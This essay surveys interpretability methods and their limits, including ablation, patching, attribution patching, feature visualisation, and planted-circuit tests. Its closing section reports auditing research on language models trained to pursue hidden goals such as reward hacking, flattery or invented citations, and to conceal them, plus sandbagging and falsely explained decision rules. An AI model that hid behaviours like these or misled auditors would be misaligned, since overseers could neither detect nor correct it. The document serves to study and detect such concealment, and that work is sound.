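Ablating components one at a time can mislead. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two values, *a* and *b*, and both are 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output.

It can help to run the experiment in reverse, starting with both parts removed and restoring them one at a time. Restoring either *a* or *b* brings the output back to 1, so both show up as important. But if the output is min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of the two, restoring one part alone has no effect, and only removing a part reveals that both matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this result, which implies that researchers have to both remove and restore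 parts to find complete circuits.

Some components of language models compensate when others are removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an early example in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave a model with 7 billion weights 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated its attention layers one at a time. They expected each ablation to lower the answer's logit by at least the amount that layer added directly, which they could calculate from its output. The logit usually fell by less. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together offset about 70 percent of the lost contribution. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that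 switches off random components and was a suspected cause because it might teach a network to manage without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the missing 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so that the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 percent of the effect came from normalization rather than from other components taking over. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every other contribution larger.

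The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. The right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong one's, and ablating all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

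Nobody could have found that group by testing every combination, since there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose eleven heads from 144. Gong and colleagues instead measure each remaining head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This takes 284 measurements. Their score ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the best method that examines only the intact model. The method requires finding the main heads first.

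*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components were already active before the ablation, working against the ablated component, so "backup" may be the wrong word for them. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to an answer's logit and a later neuron always subtracts 70 percent of whatever the first one adds, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The network then appears to have repaired 70 percent of the damage, although no component has switched on.

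The two accounts predict different results from a partial ablation. A component that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal in four models judging whether statements were true, and found that 68 of the 81 components they tested had a roughly linear response. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence for the counterweight account, but it comes from only two tasks. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the release of certain suppressing heads from the response of the rest of the model. In GPT-2 XL, it finds that the rest of the model supplies about half of the repair when ten heads are missing, and at least twice as much as the release when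 twenty are missing. Some of that response could come from other counterweights, so the result does not refute Ahmad and colleagues, but they have not yet explained all of the repair.

If they are right, redundancy should be easier to deal with. Researchers could partly predict from the weights alone how strongly a component would respond to ablating a neuron, by checking how closely what the component reads matches what the neuron writes. Because they can read all the weights, they could use them to choose the few combinations worth testing. Yeast geneticists had no such guide, so they had to make the mutants.

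### Activations that no text produces

An ablation can also mislead by putting the network into a state it never normally enters. Suppose a neuron takes the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones (again, invented numbers). To remove its information about truth, a researcher should set it to 4, halfway between. Setting it to 0 takes it far below its value for false statements. The researcher believes the signal is gone, but the later layers receive an exaggerated signal of falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues found that the usual kinds of ablation do this by an amount that varies between prompts and that the researcher neither chooses nor knows.

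Patching inserts a value from a real run, but a value that is normal by itself can be abnormal in combination with the others. Suppose that, on any text, the values of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One text puts them at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), both on the edge of the circle. Patching the second neuron's value from the second text into the first gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough patching will produce values outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes. The paper also tests three popular methods on real models, and all three move activations away from their natural distribution.

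Often this does no harm, because the later layers ignore the difference. In the worrying cases, the artificial state activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses, and this pathway may happen to produce the answer the researcher predicted. The experiment then appears to confirm a false explanation. Grant and colleagues suggest a way to keep altered activations closer to natural ones, which they describe as a first step. Potts, who thinks networks should be easier to understand than organisms, co-wrote the paper that gives this warning.

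Biologists have this problem as well, since a cell with a gene deleted is not a natural cell. Their interventions are also less precise, because deleting one gene can damage the one beside it. Usaj and colleagues estimate that this could distort the profiles of up to 7 percent of the yeast genes they tested. Setting a neuron to zero does not alter the neurons beside it. In both fields, showing that a part is necessary does not show what it does, as researchers found in 2017 when they removed a microprocessor's transistors one at a time.

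### How hard it is to find the right circuit

A clever algorithm might find a circuit without testing every subset. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much such an algorithm could help. They considered networks made only of layers of neurons, which are also a main part of language models, and treated each kind of question about circuits as a problem for a computer to solve.

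Computer scientists regard a problem as feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Adolfi and colleagues proved the following.

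| What to find | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder still) |
| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose patching produces a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
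| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron that it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

The first four problems remain hard even for networks with few layers, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several standard kinds of approximate solution. But testing for redundancy, by checking whether an output survives every possible loss within a chosen group of neurons, is feasible if the group is small, even in a large network.

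The fifth problem is feasible because we can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the change are a sufficient circuit, and the last neuron removed is one that this circuit needs. This takes at most one run per neuron. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful, and a different order of removal may lead to a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method works in much the same way, by discarding components whose removal makes little difference. They think this explains why such methods produce interesting circuits that contain superfluous parts and often fail on new inputs.

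These results don't prove that circuits in real models are hard to find. NP-hardness means only that no fast algorithm works for every possible network, assuming, as most experts do, that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. The proofs translate known hard problems into questions about networks, and training may never produce networks like the ones in the proofs. Engineers routinely solve large practical examples of other NP-complete problems, such as satisfiability in logic, and Adolfi and colleagues note that software for satisfiability might also work for some circuit questions. Training can also make a network easier to analyse, as Gao and colleagues did by forcing most weights to zero. And a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest may be enough for a researcher to understand a behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable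 guarantees.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but say that the evidence so far is against it. Their evidence is mainly that existing methods give conflicting results and find unreliable circuits. The methods themselves could be at fault, so the question seems open.

A biologist looking for the smallest set of genes that keeps a cell alive also has too many combinations to test, so these results do little to weaken the case for expecting faster progress than in biology. They are more of a problem for anyone who hopes to prove a model safe. A researcher can show that a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour on a thousand test prompts by running it on all thousand. Showing that it does so on every prompt, including those that someone might devise to cause harm, requires solving a problem from the right-hand column, where Adolfi and colleagues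 found no entry known to be feasible.

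## Gradients and what they show about every component at once

With exact access to a network, researchers can also use gradients to estimate the effect of changing each component without changing any of them. Suppose that raising one neuron's value by 0.01 raises the correct answer's logit by 0.03. The logit changes three times as much as the neuron does, so the gradient of the logit with respect to that neuron is 3. If the logit fell by 0.03 instead, the gradient would be −3, and if it stayed the same, the gradient would be 0. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it does not reliably predict the effect of large ones.

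A computer can find all the gradients together by working backwards from the output. Suppose the logit rises by 2 for every unit that value *b* rises, and *b* rises by 3 for every unit that an earlier value *a* rises. Then the logit rises by 6 for every unit that *a* rises. If *a* affects the logit by several routes, the computer multiplies along each route and adds the results. It repeats this layer by layer, back to the text, to get the gradient of the logit with respect to every value in the network. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Engineers also use it in training to decide how to adjust each weight.

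Wet labs have no equivalent of the gradient calculation, which needs the exact strength of every connection and the exact value of every unit. A cell or brain also can't be run backward from its output to its input. To learn how sensitive a cell's growth is to each of its genes, a biologist has to alter the genes one by one.

### Attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes how to use gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's value from run A into run B. For each activation, the estimate is

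change in the output measure ≈ (activation in run A − activation in run B) × gradient of the measure with respect to that activation, taken in run B.

For the questions about Michael Jordan (run A) and Babe Ruth (run B), the measure could be the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "baseball". If a neuron's value is 5 in the Jordan run and 3 in the Ruth run, and its gradient in the Ruth run is 0.4, then patching the Jordan value into the Ruth run should move the measure by about (5 − 3) × 0.4 = 0.8 towards "basketball". For a component that outputs many numbers, such as an attention head, the researcher does this for each number and adds the results.

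Testing the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small one by one takes 36,864 runs. Estimating all their effects with gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass, about as much work as four runs. The difference grows when researchers want to know at which token a component matters, because they then have to test it at each token separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion such tests for the neurons of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Estimating the effects still takes three passes. The same method can estimate the effects of connections between components. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, removed the connections with the smallest estimated effects and outperformed earlier automated methods at finding circuits.

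### Where the estimate goes wrong

Suppose a network outputs min(*x*, 1), the smaller of *x* and 1, and a patch lowers *x* from 2 to 0. When *x* is 2, small changes to it don't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and the formula predicts no change. But the output falls from 1 to 0. If a patch instead raises *x* from 0 to 2, the gradient at 0 is 1, so the formula predicts a rise of 2, but the output rises by only 1.

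Kramár and colleagues found that attention heads often cause the first kind of error. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token barely responds to a small change, although a patch may move its attention elsewhere. They also found that components can be missed because of cancellation. Suppose a component raises a logit by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the formula puts the indirect effect at −9.9, an error of only 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in language models would produce such near-cancellation.

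Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give an example from the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. One head, which detects that a name has appeared twice, has the seventh-largest true effect. The formula underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who looked only at the formula's top 20 would miss it.

The estimates are usually better for small components than for large ones. Nanda found them good for single heads but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first layer of neurons. Patching the residual stream is a big change, and the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the effect of a big change. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues measured the correlation between estimated and true effects on the same task in *RelP* (2025), where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the outputs of whole neuron layers, the correlation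 was 0.195 in GPT-2 Small and 0.006 in GPT-2 Large, the latter no better than guessing. For the outputs of attention layers, it was 0.979 in GPT-2 Small but only 0.461 in GPT-2 Large.

### Repairs

Integrated gradients, the best-known fix, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. As *x* falls from 2 to 0, the gradient of min(*x*, 1) is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in *x*, −2, gives −1, the correct change in output. But each extra point requires another backward pass, and the most careful version requires a separate series of passes for each component.

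Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects the two errors they found. For attention, it calculates exactly how a patch would change the head's relevance weights and uses gradients only for the layers after that. For cancellation, it runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. If two effects nearly cancel, blocking the layer that carries one of them reveals the other.

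Jafari and colleagues' method, RelP, changes the rules of the backward pass. Where a function is nonlinear, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input and treats that ratio as fixed. At *x* = 2, min(*x*, 1) outputs 1, so the ratio is 0.5, and RelP correctly predicts that the output will fall by 1 when *x* falls to 0. But if *x* fell only to 1, RelP would predict a fall of 0.5, when the output would not change. For neuron layers, RelP raised the correlation from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 small and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. The improvement was smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, where the correlation rose from 0.471 to 0.622.

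Zhang and Wang also calculated how fast the gradient changes and used this to correct the estimate. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Correcting only for the curvature of the patched neuron's own function made the estimates worse than no correction. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects in each task, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

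| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |

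Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days on one GPU for each task on the Llama model. The repairs work well on the Mary and John task in two of the three models, but leave errors of 40 percent or more on factual recall. That is discouraging because factual recall is one of the behaviors researchers most want to explain.

It takes less computation to measure some effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that on any one prompt many of the errors have the same sign. Its method measures 256 neurons per layer exactly by patching them, including a representative sample, and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On a model with 9 billion weights, this left 17 to 26 percent less error than using the same computing time to patch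 only the neurons with the largest estimates. It still helped on a model with 32 billion weights, where 256 neurons are about 1 percent of a layer. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts is riskier. It cut the error in average effects by at least 75 percent on factual recall, but raised it by 52 percent for one model on the Mary and John task.

Researchers can also judge these methods by the circuits they find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that RelP with one backward pass beat integrated gradients with ten in almost all settings tested. Researchers usually apply these methods to a pair of prompts, and a different pair can give a different circuit. Arora and colleagues also ran both methods without a pair, by comparing each activation with zero rather than its value in a second run. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues,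 2026) avoids the pair by looking for what the gradients of several paraphrases share. In GPT-2 small, the ten heads it ranked highest for the Mary and John task all belonged to the known circuit.

### Optimising an image to excite a neuron

A backward pass can continue to the input, where it shows how to change each pixel of an image to make a chosen neuron more active. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, until the neuron is strongly active.

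In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah argues that optimising an image to excite a neuron separates cause from correlation. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, an eye or the way the fur parts. Photographs can't easily show which, because these things appear together. But anything in an optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire more. If the image shows only an eye, the neuron is probably responding to eyes. The method can also suggest possibilities that nobody had thought to test. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training an artificial network to predict a real neuron's responses and then optimising images for that network. Olah doubts that this establishes causes equally well, since the image may contain things that excite only the artificial network.

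In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that feature visualisation can mislead even when researchers apply it directly to the network they are studying. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image. On photographs, a feather-detecting neuron worked as before. On optimised images, the circuit gave it the response of a different neuron, so its visualisation could show a doughnut or, with a small change to the circuit, the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In a second network, they made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in a layer look nearly identical without affecting accuracy.

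Few people would sabotage a network like this, although a company might want to mislead an auditor. More seriously, Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks also process optimised images differently from photographs. If a visualisation of a "cat" neuron captured the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do, but visualisations activate largely different ones. They also proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for someone who already knows a great deal about the network.

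Olah's argument is partly right, because the optimised pixels do cause the neuron to fire, but they may not be what makes it fire on photographs. Ablation and patching have the same weakness when they put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Hendrycks and Hiscott add the practical objection that visualisations that aren't cherry-picked are often too strange to match any human concept.

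### Maps that ignored the training

A saliency map uses gradients, or something derived from them, to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. Many of these maps look convincing because they highlight what people expect to matter, such as the dog in a photo rather than the grass. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a simple test, which Geirhos and colleagues credit to a 2018 study by Adebayo and others. The researchers replaced the trained weights in a network's layers with random numbers, which destroyed what those layers had learned, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the trained network is doing should change greatly, but some barely changed. Guided backpropagation, for example, gave similar maps for trained and random networks, so its maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

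Guided backpropagation changes the rules of the backward pass, so its failure is not evidence against unaltered gradients. RelP also changes them, and the best reason to trust it is that Jafari and colleagues compared it with real patching. Perfect access makes such checks easy. A researcher can randomise a copy of a network in seconds to use as a control, but a neuroscientist cannot make a copy of a brain with random connections.

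### Confirming the candidates

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses to test with more rigorous experiments. The simplest experiment is to actually patch the components with the largest estimated effects. If a component ranks high by mistake, this reveals the error with one run. A component that ranks low by mistake is a bigger problem because nobody will test it. Both flat regions and cancellation produce this kind of error.

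Kramár and colleagues partly guard against missed components by setting aside the top candidates, patching random groups of the rest, and comparing the groups that include a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component they missed. But the calculation assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, which is false when components compensate for one another.

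Sometimes gradients do not give a useful shortlist. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes when closing brackets, tried fast approximations first, but the resulting circuits did not reproduce the models' behaviour well enough. The study then used patching itself, but only on attention heads, to limit the computation needed.

Exact patching doesn't always find the best circuit either. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as a perfect score. On the Mary and John task in a small Qwen model, circuits from exact patching of every connection scored 0.49, those from attribution patching 0.15 and those from integrated gradients 0.02. Exact patching may have scored worst because it is so slow that the researchers used fewer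 examples for it. Another possible reason is that it tests each connection with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when researchers remove many together. Gradients can reduce billions of possible interventions to perhaps a thousand worth making, but researchers still have to make those, and some must change several components at once.

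## Does full access yield understanding? Tests on systems with known answers

Complete access gives researchers as much data as they can store, but an explanation has to leave out most of that data and still let people predict what the system will do in cases they have not tried. Nobody knows the right explanation of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether more data leads to better explanations. Researchers can test this more easily on a system that they can measure just as fully and whose workings they already know.

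### A chip that engineers already understood

The best-known test of this kind is Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which applied standard methods for analysing brain data to the chip behind the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulator can run the original games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of one animal.

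They knew what a good answer would look like, because electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording copied the way neuroscientists study brain damage by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200 and stopped only one for 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 all belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which the games presumably use differently while starting up. Someone who knew nothing about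 chips might instead conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games.

The other analyses also found real patterns, many of them much like those in brain recordings, without showing how the chip works.

| Analysis | What it found | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strongly "tuned" transistors | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
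| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the whole group | Very simple interactions produce the same statistics |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as the registers on the accumulator (which holds results) | In one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
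| Reducing all activity to six underlying signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Knowing this does not explain how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording had better access to this chip than biologists have to any brain, so the failure supports Lindsay's view that poor access is not the only obstacle in neuroscience. But one chip can't show how often biologists' methods hold them back and how often their measurements do.

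The paper ends with suggestions for improvement. If researchers could control the code it runs, they could make the chip repeat one arithmetic operation and see which transistors that operation needs. A better theory would also help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. Jonas and Kording also want analysis methods that search for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. They think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not with the field's current approaches.

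### How far the comparison with a chip goes

Jonas and Kording could only record the games starting up, because the simulator was too slow to play them and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for a joystick. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip, so it is hard to isolate any one of them. People who study neural networks can choose inputs that isolate one task, such as the sentences about Mary and John. Interpretability researchers therefore already do part of what Jonas and Kording recommended. But they have less theory to guide them than people studying a chip, because nobody can list the parts, like adders, that a language model must contain.

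In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an article for Stanford's neuroscience institute, Benster points out that chips and brains also respond differently to damage. A damaged chip tends either to keep running the game or to crash, while damage to a brain more often changes behaviour subtly. In one experiment on larval zebrafish, researchers destroyed small groups of neurons active during swimming. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but damage to one area thought important for swimming made them swim more often. Such graded effects carry more information than a crash. Neural networks resemble brains in this respect, since an ablation usually raises or lowers the probability of an answer.

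Benster also describes an experiment that Jonas and Kording did not try. A researcher could apply chosen voltages to a single transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a few transistors to identify the logic gates, then with an adder, and so on up to the whole chip. This would probably work, because engineers built the chip from modules. Benster adds that nobody knows whether a brain can be broken down the same way.

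*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that probing a chip reveals unusually little because engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate. Someone writing a game need not think about transistors, so a transistor's activity reveals little about the game. Training a network, by contrast, adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the final answer, and the essay argues that development and learning tie a brain's parts to its behaviour in a similar way. This would explain why researchers find neurons that respond to recognisable things in both brains and networks, but find little of the kind in a chip. The argument is persuasive, so a chip is probably a harder case than a network. Complete data may still not be enough for understanding, however, and the essay itself denies that anyone understands a language model as clearly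 as people understand how a key starts an engine.

Lindsay agrees that neuroscience's tools need testing but would test them on artificial neural networks, which are more like brains than a chip is. Work on these networks has already undermined neuroscientists' long-held assumption that a neuron's sharp response to one kind of stimulus is a sign that the neuron matters. Sharply tuned neurons in the networks turned out to matter much less than this assumption implied, and sharper tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

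Lindsay also warns that analysts who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, and that they tend to build test systems with the kind of tidy mechanism they expect to find. Lindsay would rather apply a method to a trained network that nobody understands, derive a hypothesis from the results, and test it with new experiments. This is good advice, and full access makes it practical. But several wrong hypotheses may pass the same experiments, and the surest way to discover this is to use a system whose mechanism is already known.

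### Networks with planted programs

Google DeepMind's Tracr translates a program directly into a network's weights, so the network's mechanism is known in advance. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons writes 1 in a reserved place in the residual stream if the letter is x, and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages that value over all positions so far. An interpretability method that reports a different mechanism for this network is wrong.

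Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has a place of its own, so there is no superposition. A method might therefore do well on them and fail on real models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training new networks to imitate the internal computations of compiled ones. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the new network, patched both in the same way, and penalised any difference between the outputs. They also patched the spare components and penalised any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, spare components could perform part of the computation, and the planted circuit would no longer be the true one. They produced 86 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) with natural-looking weights and known circuits.

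Gupta and colleagues used 16 networks with known circuits to compare five automatic methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them one at a time, clearly beat a rival method that looks for important components, though an earlier comparison of the two on ordinary networks had been inconclusive. Attribution patching with integrated gradients came close to ACDC, but ordinary attribution patching did poorly. Syed, Rager and Conmy had found the ordinary version better than earlier automated methods, but they had judged it against circuits that people worked out by hand, which may contain mistakes. Without known circuits to test against, researchers could easily have preferred the wrong method.

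These planted programs are small, and most have nothing to do with language. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model closer to real ones, trained on ordinary text but with only a fixed number of neurons allowed to be active at once, so researchers know exactly which units produced a layer's output. The paper compares sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input using a few features at a time. Transcoders reconstructed the output 3.8 times more accurately, and their features were 52.6 percent more similar to the true neurons. The known answer is only partial, because it identifies the correct units but not what they mean.

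Finding a circuit and explaining it are separate tasks, and most of these tests cover only the first. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests the second. AI agents are given a circuit from InterpBench and must work out what each component does. The correct answers are known from the original program.

### Looking inside and asking questions

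Safety researchers want to know whether access to a model's internals helps them find what the model conceals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and challenged four research teams to find it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of a similar kind.

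Nanda told 80,000 Hours that only some of the teams could use sparse autoencoders, and that a team with them won. The winning team's one member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well, presumably with the same tools, so skill or luck must have mattered too. Four teams and one model are too few to separate the effects of the tools and the people. A fair comparison would also have to separate access to the weights from access to the training data, because a team might find a planted goal just by reading the text used to plant it.

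Sheshadri and colleagues avoided some of these problems by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the investigation as often as needed. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

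With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best three tools did not use the model's internals. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another has it write the user's next message, and the third supplies the opening words of the model's answer. When a second AI model generated many varied prompts for these tools, success rose to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 percent. Without the second model's prompts, the agent did no better with these tools than with chat.

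The effect of tools that read or change activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table gives the average for five such tools, compared with chat alone.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training to conceal it | Effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating answers that conceal it | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Imitating answers that conceal it | Almost none |
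| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitation, with penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Imitation, with penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

A useful tool can still make an investigation worse if it distracts the agent. "Honesty steering", which changes activations to make a model more truthful, cut success to 22.3 percent overall. It often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent wasted time on those. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code.

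Internal tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. But with two of the questioning tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

Questioning did better than the internal tools in these tests, but that may not hold more generally. Raw text continuation did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates above 80 percent, probably because continuing a document resembles that training. A dangerous tendency that emerged by itself would not have been learned from such documents. Several of the internal tools were also limited to activations from just 50 generic prompts, and a better investigator might get more out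 of them. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a contest involving models that deliberately underperformed on tests, in which questioning alone was not enough to identify those models. On the other hand, they point out that planting a behaviour by brief additional training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which should have made the test models easier to interpret than natural ones.

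In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what tools for inspecting a model's internals add when questioning the model fails. Such a tool can appear to work even when the investigator could have learned the same thing by asking. To control for this, they trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule might be to say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to explain it confidently using the wrong facts.

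An AI investigator saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus either the model's own explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. It then predicted the model's decisions on 90 more inputs. When the model's explanation was correct, it helped at least as much as any interpretability tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and RelP, the modified backward pass from Jafari and colleagues, helped most. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations into token predictions) did not reliably help.

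Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. If *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the investigator already has, then

greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2).

Here *I* is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. A tool that supplies 0.005 nats can therefore add at most 5 percentage points, even for a perfect investigator, and a tool that only repeats the model's earlier output adds nothing.

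Their analysis suggests why most of the tools failed. Gradients show which facts would change the decision. The other tools give accurate data about the model's activations, but that data mostly shows which facts are in the input and what their values are, which the investigator can already read.

This test limits the investigator to ten inputs, whereas anyone with the weights could run the model on the other 90. That would use full access effectively, but it would not explain anything or help with an input that nobody thought to try.

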